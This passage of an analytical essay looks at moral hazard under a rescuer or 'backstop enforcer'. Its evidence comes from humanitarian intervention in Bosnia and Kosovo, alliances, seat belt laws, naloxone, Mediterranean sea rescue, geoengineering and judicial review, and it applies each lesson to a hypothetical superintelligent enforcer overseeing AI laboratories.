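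## Do states and rebels gamble when a stronger power may step in?

Unlike the rescuers in the last section, who used money, a backstop enforcer would use force, as outside powers do when they enter a civil war or defend an ally. A central bank can save one bank without ruining another, but an army that protects one side in a war usually weakens the other. The protected side may therefore hope to win as well as survive.

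### Bosnia and Kosovo

Humanitarian intervention is outside action mainly meant to protect civilians from their own state, and it ranges from sanctions to bombing and sending troops. Alan Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), argues that the hope of intervention has caused some of the massacres that intervention is supposed to prevent. Governments that massacre a minority are often retaliating for a revolt. The political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr counted 44 mass killings between 1943 and 1988, and in at least 30 the victims' group had first challenged the state.

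A weak group would normally avoid a revolt it could not survive, but it may take the risk if it expects outsiders to step in. Some rebels even provoke a massacre to bring the outsiders in, much as an owner might burn down an insured house. The outsiders often arrive too late to protect the civilians.

Bosnia was part of Yugoslavia, which began to break up in 1991. About 44 per cent of Bosnia's people were Muslims, and most of the rest were Serbs or Croats. The Serbs, who had the Yugoslav army behind them, threatened war if Bosnia left as a single state. Its Muslim leaders could have kept Bosnia in Yugoslavia, or accepted a European plan to divide it into ethnic cantons before independence. They agreed to each at some point, but backed out and declared independence in March 1992. Serb forces soon controlled about 70 per cent of the country. The war killed about 100,000 people, most of them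 Muslims, and ended after three and a half years in a division similar to the one the Muslim leaders had rejected.

Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders to find out why they took the risk. He tested whether they had disbelieved the Serb threats, expected a massacre whatever they did, or thought they could win alone. Most of them denied all of this. Hasan Cengic, who secretly bought weapons for them, said they knew they were "very, very, very weak". But nearly all had believed that foreign governments would defend Bosnia once they recognized it as a state. Another leader, Omer Behmen, said they had to keep fighting until other countries were drawn in.

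The timing fits this account. Serb forces were busy in Croatia in 1991, but Bosnia's leaders did not secede then because foreign governments were not yet ready to recognize Bosnia. They seceded in 1992, months before their own militia was ready, because they feared that the offer of recognition would lapse. American officials had encouraged Bosnia's president to drop the canton plan. The officials hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs and did not mean to promise protection, but Bosnia's leaders inferred a guarantee. They expected several thousand deaths, and their people suffered many times that number.

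Ethnic Albanians made up 80 to 90 per cent of the population of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Serbia ended the province's self-government in 1989 and removed Albanians from most government jobs, but they resisted peacefully for about eight years. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) then began a rebellion it knew it could not win alone. One of its commanders told Kuperman that its attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "more vicious". An Albanian negotiator told the BBC that each civilian death brought intervention nearer.

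Serb forces killed several hundred civilians in 1998. When NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serb forces expelled 850,000 Albanians, about half the Albanian population, and killed about 10,000. Serbia's government gave in after 11 weeks. The rebels said they had no regrets, because they had expected heavier losses.

The Bosnian leaders gambled on a rescuer that was slower than they expected, but the KLA judged its rescuer correctly. A faster and more reliable rescuer might have saved many Bosnians, but it would also have given the KLA more reason to start a war.

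Kuperman suggests several reasons why the Serb side did not hold back, even though the prospect of intervention should have frightened it. When a promise of intervention is uncertain, each side may believe whatever suits it. A government may also fight one minority to discourage the others, or try to crush a revolt before outsiders can arrive.

### Doubts about the evidence

Leaders who lost a war have a motive to say that foreigners misled them, so Kuperman checked the interviews against news reports from the time and the accounts of political opponents. The most convincing check is a 1993 press report that described the Kosovo Albanians' plan to fight until foreign forces joined in. It appeared nearly five years before the rebellion began, so it could not have been invented to excuse it.

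The Bosnian case is less clear. Two of the officials said Muslims would have suffered violence even if Bosnia had stayed in Yugoslavia. Most of the leaders said they would still have seceded if they had known how little help would come, but only after finding more weapons and foreign support. If so, the guarantee mainly affected how well they prepared. The bank in Repullo's model responds similarly, making the same loans but holding less cash. Kuperman thinks the leaders might instead have accepted the canton plan, which would make the guarantee's effect much larger.

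*Gambling on Humanitarian Intervention* (Crawford and Kuperman, 2006) includes sceptics who see possible errors in blaming intervention for civil violence and offer other explanations. One of them, Jon Western, also disputes the claim that mass killings are usually retaliation. In *Some Caution, Please*, Veronika Bílková objects that economists developed the idea of moral hazard for insurance, and that it must be redefined to fit humanitarian intervention. Her objection is fair for the comparison with insurance fraud in particular. An owner who burns down an insured house collects the money, but the villagers who died in Kosovo had not chosen the KLA's strategy and gained nothing from it.

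A wider study finds no general tendency for intervention to cause wars. Gibilisco and Montero (2022), in *Do Major-Power Interventions Encourage the Onset of Civil Conflict?*, used data from the second half of the twentieth century to estimate how likely each major power was to intervene in each country, including countries that had no civil war. They then calculated that the risk of civil war would have risen worldwide if the major powers had committed to intervening less, and that a commitment to intervene more would have had little effect.

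The United States was an exception, since promising to intervene more would have raised the risk if it alone had done so. So Kuperman may be right about rebels who hope for American help but wrong about intervention in general. Major powers also intervene to support governments, which gives potential rebels a reason not to fight.

### A rescuer that takes no side

In *The Road to Hell?*, Kydd and Straus (2013) built a model to determine when rescue does more good than harm. As Kydd (2017) later described it in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, the government and the rebels first bargain. If they fail to agree, the government decides how many atrocities to commit, and a third party then decides whether to intervene.

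Kydd and Straus accept that the third party can encourage rebellion by strengthening a weak group and reducing the losses from war. They find that this effect is weaker if the third party is fairly neutral, and if those who decide on war face other losses in place of the ones intervention prevents. They conclude that, with suitable institutions, a firmer commitment to stop atrocities would reduce them overall.

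A simpler example with invented numbers shows why neutrality and these other costs matter. Suppose a government offers self-rule to a minority whose leaders value it at 20. They value independence at 100 but would have to fight for it. Rebelling is worth 100 times their chance of winning, minus their losses from the war.

| What outsiders do | Chance that the rebels win | Cost of war to their leaders | Value of rebelling |
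|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30 | −10 |
| Stop the massacres and nothing else | 20% | 15 | 5 |
| Fight for the rebels once massacres begin | 70% | 30 | 40 |
| Fight for the rebels, but penalize leaders who started the war | 70% | 55 | 15 |

The leaders reject the government's offer only in the third case. A neutral rescuer makes defeat less terrible but does not make victory more likely, so self-rule remains the better choice. With the penalty in the last row, self-rule is also the better choice, even though the rescuer takes the rebels' side.

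A neutral rescuer can still encourage rebellion. If the rebels had a 40 per cent chance of winning by themselves, rebellion would be worth 10 without a rescuer and 25 with a neutral one, so they would fight. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* reports a similar result from another model, in which interventions that make war less destructive for everyone also make conflict more likely.

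A government facing the rebels in the third row could avoid war by offering them something worth more than 40. The guarantee would then bring the minority a better deal without violence. Kydd argues that such deals often fail because people willing to lead a rebellion against a much stronger state tend to be gamblers, since cautious people do not volunteer. Gamblers undervalue a safe compromise, so they may reject any offer the government is prepared to make.

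It is also hard to stop massacres without helping one side, because governments often kill civilians to help defeat rebels. Kydd, writing about the war in Syria, therefore compares two policies. The first helps the rebels regardless of how the government behaves. In Kydd's model, the government responds by committing more atrocities to offset that help. The second punishes the government for each atrocity, for example by bombing its forces, so that it no longer gains from killing civilians.

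Kydd also argues that strengthening rebels until they match the government prolongs wars. Civil wars that ended in victory lasted about 6 years on average, and those that ended in negotiation lasted about 15. These averages are weak evidence for his argument, because the two sides may negotiate only after years of failing to win.

The tax on atrocities can still encourage rebellion. Kydd finds that it is more likely to do good overall if atrocities have little effect on who wins and if the rebels care little about civilian deaths. The second condition helps because rebels who never worried about massacres will not become bolder when someone prevents them. These rebels are like the laboratory in the earlier example, which ignored most of the harm it might do. A later paper, *Penalizing Atrocities* (Kydd, 2022), finds that penalties can make war more likely and still reduce the killing of civilians,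 because fewer are killed in each war.

### Defence pacts

States may gamble on a guarantee too. Benson (2012) explains in *Time Consistency and Entrapment* that a promise to defend an ally may deter the ally's enemies but also shields the ally from some of the risks of its own aggression. In Benson's theory, leaders bargain harder with an adversary when they expect a defender to help them if talks fail and war begins.

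Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, agree that allies do not bear the full consequences of actions that lead to war, but they show that this can prevent wars. An aggressor may leave a country alone because an ally's support makes that country more willing to fight back.

Suppose a small state's neighbour demands a province worth 10, and a war over it would inflict losses of 6 on each side. Alone, the small state would have a 30 per cent chance of keeping the province. Fighting would be worth 3 − 6 = −3, so it would give in. An ally then promises troops, which raise the chance to 50 per cent, and agrees to bear 4 of the small state's losses. Fighting is now worth 5 − 2 = 3, so the small state would resist. Its resistance is a case of moral hazard, because it would still give in if it had to bear all 6 itself. But a war is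 now worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the neighbour, so it does not make the demand and there is no war.

The same promise could also start a war. If the small state wanted to seize a province at the same odds and costs, fighting alone would again be worth −3, and fighting with the ally's help would be worth 3. To deter attacks without encouraging such a war, the ally could promise to help only if the small state was attacked first.

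Brett Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), a statistical study of past disputes, found that promises to defend a state against attack make disputes less likely, while promises to support a state that attacks others make them more likely. Outsiders' promises to stay neutral also make disputes more likely, presumably because an attacker has fewer opponents to fear.

Allies can also restrain each other. In *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014), Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Leeds argue that a threatened state may follow its ally's advice to make concessions if it values the alliance enough. Michael Beckley looked for conflicts that allies had dragged the United States into since 1945, and reported only five possible cases in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015): two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thinks even these cases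 are far from clear. One reason he gives for how few there are is that the United States writes loopholes into its treaties.

Loopholes in a guarantee limit moral hazard but may leave an enemy unsure whether the guarantor will fight. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson cites the standard example of Britain in the July 1914 crisis. Britain would neither promise Germany that it would stay neutral nor extend its loose commitments to France and Russia, and people have blamed this vagueness for the war that followed.

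A guarantee can also change whether states help one another. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker that targets its victims one at a time, while the others decide whether to help. Collective-defence treaties encourage them to help by leaving them worse off if they do nothing. But if the attacker has more than two potential victims, protecting the later ones can make a state in the middle less willing to defend the first. Moral hazard under a last-resort enforcer might likewise include failing to help neighbours, as well as open recklessness.

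### Which side the guarantor favours

In Bosnia and Kosovo, outsiders favoured the weaker side, which then gambled. When the guarantor supports the government, the government becomes bolder instead. Cunningham (2016), in *Preventing Civil War*, finds that states more firmly under a stronger power's protection have fewer civil wars but more repression. The government's opponents see no chance of winning by force, so they protest in other ways, and rulers have less to fear from mistreating them. No Warsaw Pact country had a civil war during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union claimed the right to defend communist governments against revolt, but a count of civil wars leaves out repression.

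These cases suggest that a partisan guarantee emboldens whichever side it favours. An enforcer can also favour a side without meaning to, because even a demand that both sides stop fighting can help the side that is losing. In October 1998, the threat of NATO bombing forced Serb troops to stop an offensive that had nearly defeated the KLA. The rebels used the ceasefire to regroup and retake territory, and the war resumed. Kuperman believes that the Serbs would otherwise have ended the rebellion with the loss of a few hundred lives. This is a guess about what would have happened, but the KLA's own military leader agreed that the ceasefire had been very useful.

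A superintelligent enforcer could face this problem on a larger scale. Suppose it prevented every nuclear attack but ignored ordinary wars. The rule would treat all states alike, but a country that relied on nuclear weapons to deter a neighbour with a larger army would lose its main protection. An invasion would become more likely because the neighbour would be confident that the war could not become nuclear.

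### Whether help depends on conduct

A guarantor might also discourage gambling by helping only those who behave well. In Kosovo the incentives ran the other way. Western governments paid little attention to eight years of peaceful resistance, but became far more involved once the KLA began shooting. Their help depended on the Serbs' conduct rather than the rebels', and the rebels had found a way to make the Serbs behave worse.

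Kuperman would reverse these incentives. Outsiders would reward states for meeting the grievances of peaceful groups, and would not intervene on behalf of rebels unless the state's retaliation was grossly disproportionate. The proposal depends on rebels believing that outsiders will stay out, and they may not. NATO officials repeatedly said that they would not serve as the KLA's air force, but the rebels calculated that pictures of dead civilians would change their minds. A few refusals might convince rebels, as Russia's default convinced investors in 1998, but civilians who had never chosen to rebel would die.

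*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) suggests that intervening at random may sometimes be best. Certain intervention gives those who would gain from it a reason to start a war, but the other side may attack if there is sure to be no intervention. Like the coin-tossing enforcer described earlier, a guarantor that intervenes at random leaves some people to die whom it could have saved.

It would be better to protect the civilians every time and deny the rebels what they wanted. Outsiders could, for example, stop a massacre while refusing to recognize a state whose leaders had provoked it. This is one way to impose the other penalties that Kydd and Straus recommend, but it would be hard to do. Once outsiders have driven an army from a province, somebody must govern it, and the rebels may be the only organized group left. Refusing recognition would also punish ordinary people who wanted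 independence and had no part in the provocation.

Alliances have an easier version of the problem, because allies can limit their promise of help to cases where a member is attacked, and it is often clear whose army crossed the border. An enforcer with good surveillance might identify subtler provocations, such as small raids meant to draw a violent response. It would still have to decide how much to blame the raiders and how much to blame the side that responded.

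### Wars that never happened

Kuperman chose two rebellions that led to massacres. These cases can show that hope of rescue contributed to a war, but not how often it does. In 1995, according to Gurr's figures, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were in serious violent rebellion. Some of the others may have hoped for rescue and stayed peaceful anyway. Some governments may also have held back from massacres for fear of intervention, as Kuperman accepts. Such cases are hard to study because researchers cannot interview the leaders of a rebellion that never began, and a government that decided against a massacre is unlikely to announce it.

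Gibilisco and Montero reduce this problem by including countries without civil wars. But they have to infer what rebels expected from how often major powers intervened. Their results therefore depend on assuming that rebels judged the odds of intervention roughly correctly, which the Bosnian leaders did not do.

Studies of alliances have a different selection problem, because states choose their allies. Countries in danger have the most reason to seek a guarantee, which can make alliances look as if they cause wars. Guarantors can also turn away reckless partners, which makes alliances look safer than they would be if anyone could join. Beckley's list has only five cases, and it covers a country that chose its allies and wrote loopholes into its agreements with them. A backstop enforcer that protected the whole world would also have to protect governments that no cautious ally would accept.

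## Do people take more risk when rescue or protection is at hand?

Road crashes, drug overdoses and dangerous sea crossings number in the thousands, so researchers can sometimes estimate how much of the benefit of protection is lost because people take more risk. Wars are too few, and too different from one another, to show precisely how much people respond to the hope of rescue.

### Car safety rules

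In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of what they would have been without the rules, and found no overall reduction. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), deaths inside cars had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. Peltzman tentatively suggested that people in safer cars drove more "intensely".

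That is an offset of 100 per cent. If the engineers were right about the devices, drivers must have had about 20 per cent more crashes of the kind that used to be fatal. Economists now call this sort of response the Peltzman effect.

The evidence for a full offset was weak. Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) relied on equations fitted to national death rates over time, and *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* found those equations too unstable to support predictions. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) also found some offset, but the engineering gains were much larger. In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) thought the offset was large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls the 1975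 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still stands by the theory and says that critics dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

### Seat belt laws

New York began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by the end of 1995. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the staggered timing to study all the states from 1983 to 1997. They also had data on seat belt use, which most earlier studies lacked.

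People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of these figures is misleading. It shows more deaths, both inside and outside cars, in places with more belt use, which looks like strong evidence for Peltzman. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and a weaker law raised it by about 11.

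If seat belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises, because belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in deaths outside cars, and deaths inside cars fell. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4 to 8 per cent of all road deaths, compared with the 5,536 lives the government had expected to save.

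If careless driving explained that whole shortfall, the offset would be between 46 and 73 per cent. But the same carelessness should have killed more pedestrians too. A more likely explanation for at least part of the shortfall is that cautious people, who were already less likely to crash, are the first to obey a belt law.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter kind of law cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, while the weaker kind had a smaller and less certain effect. In their main results, they again found no increase in deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, most versions of the analysis showed a rise in these deaths after states moved from the weaker law to the stricter one.

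Even if that increase is real, it is unlikely to cancel the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's period, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them. A 5 per cent fall in the first group would save 1,750 lives a year, while a 10 per cent rise in the second would add 500 deaths. The laws would still save about 1,250 lives a year overall, though pedestrians could reasonably object to the added risk.

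Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think the offset is larger than this. They point out that laboratory tests and studies of crash reports find that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, whereas studies of whole populations find about 10 per cent. Crash reports leave out everyone who did not crash, so a driver who takes more risk because of the belt, crashes and survives is counted as a life saved.

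That is a good reason to distrust crash reports, but the two sets of figures also measure different things. Suppose a belt halves the wearer's chance of dying and nobody drives differently. Raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would then cut deaths inside cars by about 17 per cent, because most people were wearing belts already. That is about 15 per cent of all road deaths, which is the figure comparable with Cohen and Einav's 4 to 8 per cent. The gap between these figures is much narrower than the gap between 50 and 10 per cent.

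### Airbags and racing cars

Studies of individual drivers can show who bought the protection and what happened next. For *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. Careful drivers were the most likely to buy cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers used the extra safety to reach their destinations faster.

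The data are too limited to support a firm conclusion. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20 per cent, the same reduction government engineers had predicted for injuries in general. But the margin of error runs from a cut of nearly 70 per cent to an increase of nearly 30 per cent, so the results are consistent with anything from no offset to a complete one.

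The effect is clearer in motor racing, where drivers win by going as close to the limit as they dare. Formula One cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, but *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that drivers became more reckless and the number of casualties stayed about the same. Their response was larger when the analysis considered only the chance that an accident would be fatal to the driver. A backstop enforcer offers a similar kind of protection, since it also acts after something has gone wrong.

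NASCAR, the American stock-car series, made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which the Fraser Institute quotes, found that serious injuries to drivers then almost disappeared, while accidents per race increased. The drivers took more risk, but the restraint worked so well that this hardly affected their own safety.

### Naloxone

Naloxone, a drug that temporarily reverses an opioid overdose, is closer to a rescue than a seat belt is, because the person overdosing is usually unconscious and somebody else has to give it. Since 2010 a growing number of US states have passed laws that make naloxone easier for ordinary people to obtain and use. Opponents feared these laws would encourage drug use. Paul LePage, as governor of Maine, vetoed one such bill partly for that reason, according to a Cato Institute research brief.

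*The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) compared states that passed these laws at different times. After a law passed, opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts increased, and opioid deaths did not measurably fall. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018), found that the effects came mainly from urban areas. It also found a 14 per cent increase in opioid deaths in the Midwest and some signs that people had turned to fentanyl, a particularly potent opioid.

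A modest change in behaviour could produce the national result. Suppose a law saves one in ten of the people who would otherwise have died. An 11 per cent increase in overdoses would then return deaths to their previous level.

*With a Little Help from My Friends* reports a more hopeful result from death records for 1999 to 2014, with 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid deaths in states after they adopted a naloxone access law. If that is right, any added risk-taking fell far short of cancelling out the laws' benefit.

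A changing drug supply may explain the disagreement. Fentanyl, which makes an overdose more likely to kill, was spreading through the United States in the mid-2010s, faster in some regions than in others. If it reached the Midwest at about the time those states were passing their laws, deaths would have risen there with or without naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that the laws themselves may have increased fentanyl use, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart if the laws and fentanyl arrived together.

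The evidence on emergency visits is also ambiguous, because some of what looks like moral hazard may simply result from keeping people alive. Someone who would have died without naloxone may go to hospital instead, and may overdose again a month later. A person who survives three overdoses can add three visits to the records without taking more risk than before. The increase in thefts is harder to explain this way, but people who survive also go on needing money for drugs.

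The national evidence on deaths therefore ranges from a fall of about a tenth to no measurable change. Doleac and Mukherjee think naloxone has a clear role and do not conclude that states should withhold it, but they think it may do little to reduce total deaths unless states take other measures as well.

### Rescue in the Mediterranean

More than 15,000 migrants died or went missing between North Africa and southern Europe in the decade after 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Moral hazard and migration* (2024). European governments had increased search and rescue patrols in 2013 because of earlier deaths. Some politicians have since argued that the patrols attract more migrants.

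Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2024), in *Migrants at Sea*, examined how smugglers responded to rescue patrols. Because conditions at sea change from day to day independently of rescue policy, the researchers could estimate how far bad weather deterred smugglers when patrols were more or less active. With more rescue at hand, smugglers sent boats out in worse weather and replaced seaworthy boats with flimsy rafts. Deiana and colleagues conclude that this cancelled the intended safety benefit and made the crossing more dangerous.

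Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, studied whether rescue operations lead more people to attempt the crossing. They modelled the number of attempted crossings between 2011 and 2020, a period that included Italy's Mare Nostrum rescue operation, later rescues by private groups, and a policy of returning boats to Libya. They then tested which of many factors, including rescue operations and exchange rates, best predicted changes in that number (Scimex, *Search-and-rescue operations don't appear to drive Mediterranean migrant boat crossings*). Rescue operations did not help to explain the changes; conflict and economic or environmental conditions seemed to matter more.

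These findings are compatible, because the number of people who cross and the danger of each crossing can change separately. In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people cross whether or not there are rescue patrols. Without patrols, the death rate is 1 per cent on sturdy boats and 10 per cent on rafts. Patrols halve both rates.

| | On sturdy boats | On rafts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patrols | 8,000 | 2,000 | 280 |
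| Patrols, same boats as before | 8,000 | 2,000 | 140 |
| Patrols, half the migrants on rafts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 275 |
| Patrols, most of the migrants on rafts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 410 |

In the last row, deaths rise by almost half even though the patrols have attracted nobody, so a researcher who counted only crossings would find no effect.

The studies may still disagree to some extent. If rafts made the journey cheaper, at least a few more people probably tried it, and a model of total crossings could easily miss a small increase among the large swings that wars and prices cause. The estimates by Deiana and colleagues depend on their model of how smugglers and migrants make decisions. Rescue was probably not a main cause of migration across the central Mediterranean, but it is much less certain how many deaths it prevented or caused.

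Deiana and colleagues also find that the patrols probably left migrants better off as a group, despite the greater danger. Presumably some of them could now afford a journey they wanted to make. Interviews in *Sea rescue in the Mediterranean*, by the German migration research institute DeZIM, suggest that migrants are largely aware of the risks, so the smugglers were probably not just deceiving them. Deiana and colleagues favour restricting the supply of rafts and opening more legal routes. Like Farhi and Tirole's rule that banks must hold cash, restricting rafts limits the risky response without threatening to withhold rescue.

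### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a small fraction of sunlight back into space. Nobody has deployed it on a large scale, but some scientists propose it as a temporary backstop in case countries do not cut greenhouse gas emissions fast enough. Many people worry that the mere prospect of using it will lead countries to cut emissions less.

*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "moral hazard" is the wrong term for geoengineering's effect on other efforts to limit climate damage, because one would simply be replacing the other. It still calls the effect "clearly real" and expects vested interests to use geoengineering as one more excuse for doing too little.

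Researchers can test the idea with surveys or games. In a survey experiment, only some people read about geoengineering, and then everyone says how strongly they support cutting emissions. They lose nothing by giving an answer they would not act on, whereas players in a game stand to lose real money. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) had groups of players decide whether to cooperate to prevent a shared loss when they could also use a risky technology to protect themselves. Moral hazard should have reduced cooperation, but the threat of the technology tended to increase it. A similar game with players in unequal positions also produced more investment in cutting emissions.

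The word "threat" probably explains the result. The technology could do harm, so players had a reason to make it unnecessary. The laboratory in the earlier example loses 8 in a catastrophe and nothing when the enforcer steps in. Fear of the enforcer would make it more careful than it would be with no enforcer only if it lost more than 8 from each intervention, however reliable the enforcer was.

A frightening backstop can therefore encourage care, but we can infer little from this about a safe one. If geoengineering came to look cheap and harmless, people would fear it less. The players in these games also had no coal mines to protect or voters to please, so the games cannot test the claim about vested interests. Observing real politics may never settle the question either. *Facts and Myths*, from SRM360, a website about geoengineering proposals, notes that the effect on emissions would be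 difficult to determine even afterwards, because nobody could observe the same world without geoengineering.

### Where the offset was largest

Drivers fasten their seat belts on every trip, yet there is little sign that belts make them reckless. People must know about protection to respond to it, but the most visible kinds don't necessarily cause the most carelessness. The difference between ordinary drivers and racing drivers is probably what they stand to gain. A racing driver who takes a corner faster may win, while a commuter who does so saves a few seconds and still has to fear an injury, a repair bill or a fine. A laboratory racing its rivals to a valuable discovery is more like the racing driver.

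An enforcer's visibility may still affect how much risk people take. If it seldom acted, as Bostrom imagines, people might hardly think about it until its first spectacular rescue, and become careless only after that. Studies of its early years would then underestimate how much carelessness the guarantee eventually causes.

The smugglers seem to have responded strongly to the prospect of rescue, even though they do not drown when a raft sinks. This is surprising because the laboratory example suggested that actors who already ignore most of the harm they do will hardly respond to a guarantee. The smugglers' passengers had probably been holding them back, since few people will pay to board a raft that cannot reach Italy. More will pay if a ship may pick them up on the way. Deposit insurance in the American farm states removed a similar restraint on banks, and an enforcer could do the same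 for a laboratory, even one that cared nothing for its own survival.

People the protection doesn't cover may also be hurt, such as the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, whom seat belts didn't protect, and theft victims, who gained nothing from naloxone. The protection can also leave out some kinds of harm, such as the extra crashes in NASCAR or the minor accidents in the laboratory example.

The strength of the protection also matters, as it did for the laboratory. A naloxone law that saves one person in ten leaves much less room for extra risk than a belt that halves the chance of dying in a crash. Drivers and smugglers also see accidents often enough to learn roughly how much their protection is worth. Laboratories under an enforcer that had never failed would have no failures to learn from.

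## Does a final check make the earlier checks careless?

A world with a backstop enforcer would still have regulators, inspectors and safety officers. If they trusted the enforcer to catch whatever they missed, they might check less carefully, and laboratories could take more risk without anybody noticing. Lawyers have worried for over a century that courts make legislators less careful in a similar way.

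### Legislators and courts

American courts can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution. The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer complained in the 1890s that legislators therefore felt little responsibility for keeping their laws constitutional: "if we are wrong, they say, the courts will correct it."

In *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation*, Tushnet (1995) separates two problems in Thayer's complaint. Debilitation is carelessness, where legislators ignore the constitution and count on the courts to remove bad laws. Policy distortion is closer to overdeterrence, since legislators choose less effective policies that are easier to defend in court. The same legislator might think too little about the constitution when reforming welfare and focus too much on the Supreme Court when voting on sexually explicit material online.

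Both problems have examples outside the United States. In France, the political scientist Alec Stone found that legislators gave up some of their aims to reduce the risk that the Constitutional Council would strike down their bills. In Canada, a legislature can keep a law in force even if it conflicts with certain constitutional rights. Some American scholars hoped that this power would keep legislators responsible while courts reviewed laws actively, but Tushnet concludes that it has not worked that way. If Tushnet is right, humans might also grow careless under an enforcer even if they had the formal power to overrule it.

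Thayer wanted courts to strike down only laws that were unconstitutional beyond any rational doubt. He expected the public to insist that legislators take care of the rest, because nobody else would. A backstop enforcer similarly leaves everything short of catastrophe to others. Regulators would still have to prevent ordinary accidents themselves, but they could stop worrying about catastrophes, where their mistakes would do the most harm.

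### When a court rescues politicians from bad laws

Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, model a politician who takes drastic action in a supposed emergency in order to look competent. With the numbers they use in several examples, the model works like this:

1. There is an 80 per cent chance that times are normal and the usual policy is best. Otherwise a drastic policy is best.
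2. A competent leader knows which policy is right. An incompetent one knows only the odds, and voters cannot tell the two apart.
3. The leader chooses. Competent leaders take drastic action only when it is needed. If incompetent leaders never took it, drastic action would prove competence, so an incompetent leader who wants to be re-elected sometimes bluffs.
4. A judge who wants the right policy, and has some evidence about which one that is, can strike down a drastic policy.
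5. Voters see the leader's choice and the judge's ruling, and then vote.

A leader who expects the judge to block a bad policy has less reason to fear its results and more reason to bluff. Fox and Stephenson call this the "bailout effect." But a ruling against the leader hurts the leader's reputation, and incompetent leaders lose in court more often than competent ones. This "legitimation effect" can make bluffing less attractive.

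In one example, half of all leaders are competent. If the judge's evidence is hardly better than a coin toss, the judge always defers to the leader. Incompetent leaders then bluff 12 per cent of the time, and the country gets the right policy 86.4 per cent of the time. If the judge's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the judge acts on it. Incompetent leaders then bluff 15 per cent of the time, and the country gets the right policy slightly less often, 86.3 per cent of the time, despite the judge's better evidence.

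Review can still improve policy. If leaders behaved the same with or without a judge, review would never make policy worse on average, because this judge knows when to defer. Review therefore does harm only if it increases bluffing, and even then the judge may correct enough mistakes to make up for it. In another example, only one leader in five is competent, and the judge strikes down every drastic policy. With review, incompetent leaders bluff 20 per cent of the time instead of 15, but the country gets the right policy 80 per cent of the time instead of 77. However, voters can no longer learn anything about a leader's competence from what the leader does.

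Fox and Stephenson also find that review is more likely to help when leaders care mostly about re-election. Leaders who care enough about policy do not bluff, so a judge cannot improve on their choices and may block some good ones.

A regulator who approves a dangerous experiment to please voters resembles the bluffing leader. If the enforcer publicly overruled the regulator, the embarrassment might encourage care. But if it quietly repaired the damage, as Bostrom's "subtle enforcer" might, only the bailout effect would remain. Fox and Stephenson make the same point about courts that rule only after an election, when voters can no longer react.

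In Fox and Stephenson's main model, the judge's information alone is not enough to justify drastic action, but a superintelligent enforcer might know far more than any regulator. Fox and Stephenson point out that if the judge is well informed, an incompetent leader might propose drastic action just to get the judge's opinion. A regulator might likewise approve a doubtful experiment to see whether the enforcer objected. Fox and Stephenson show that review can leave voters worse off even when the judge is this well informed.

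A court can fully rescue a legislator only if it overturns a law before the law does damage. Ward and Gabel, in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*, therefore extend the model to distinguish review before a law takes effect from review afterwards. An enforcer has to act before a catastrophe, so it would offer the more complete rescue.

### More guards and less security

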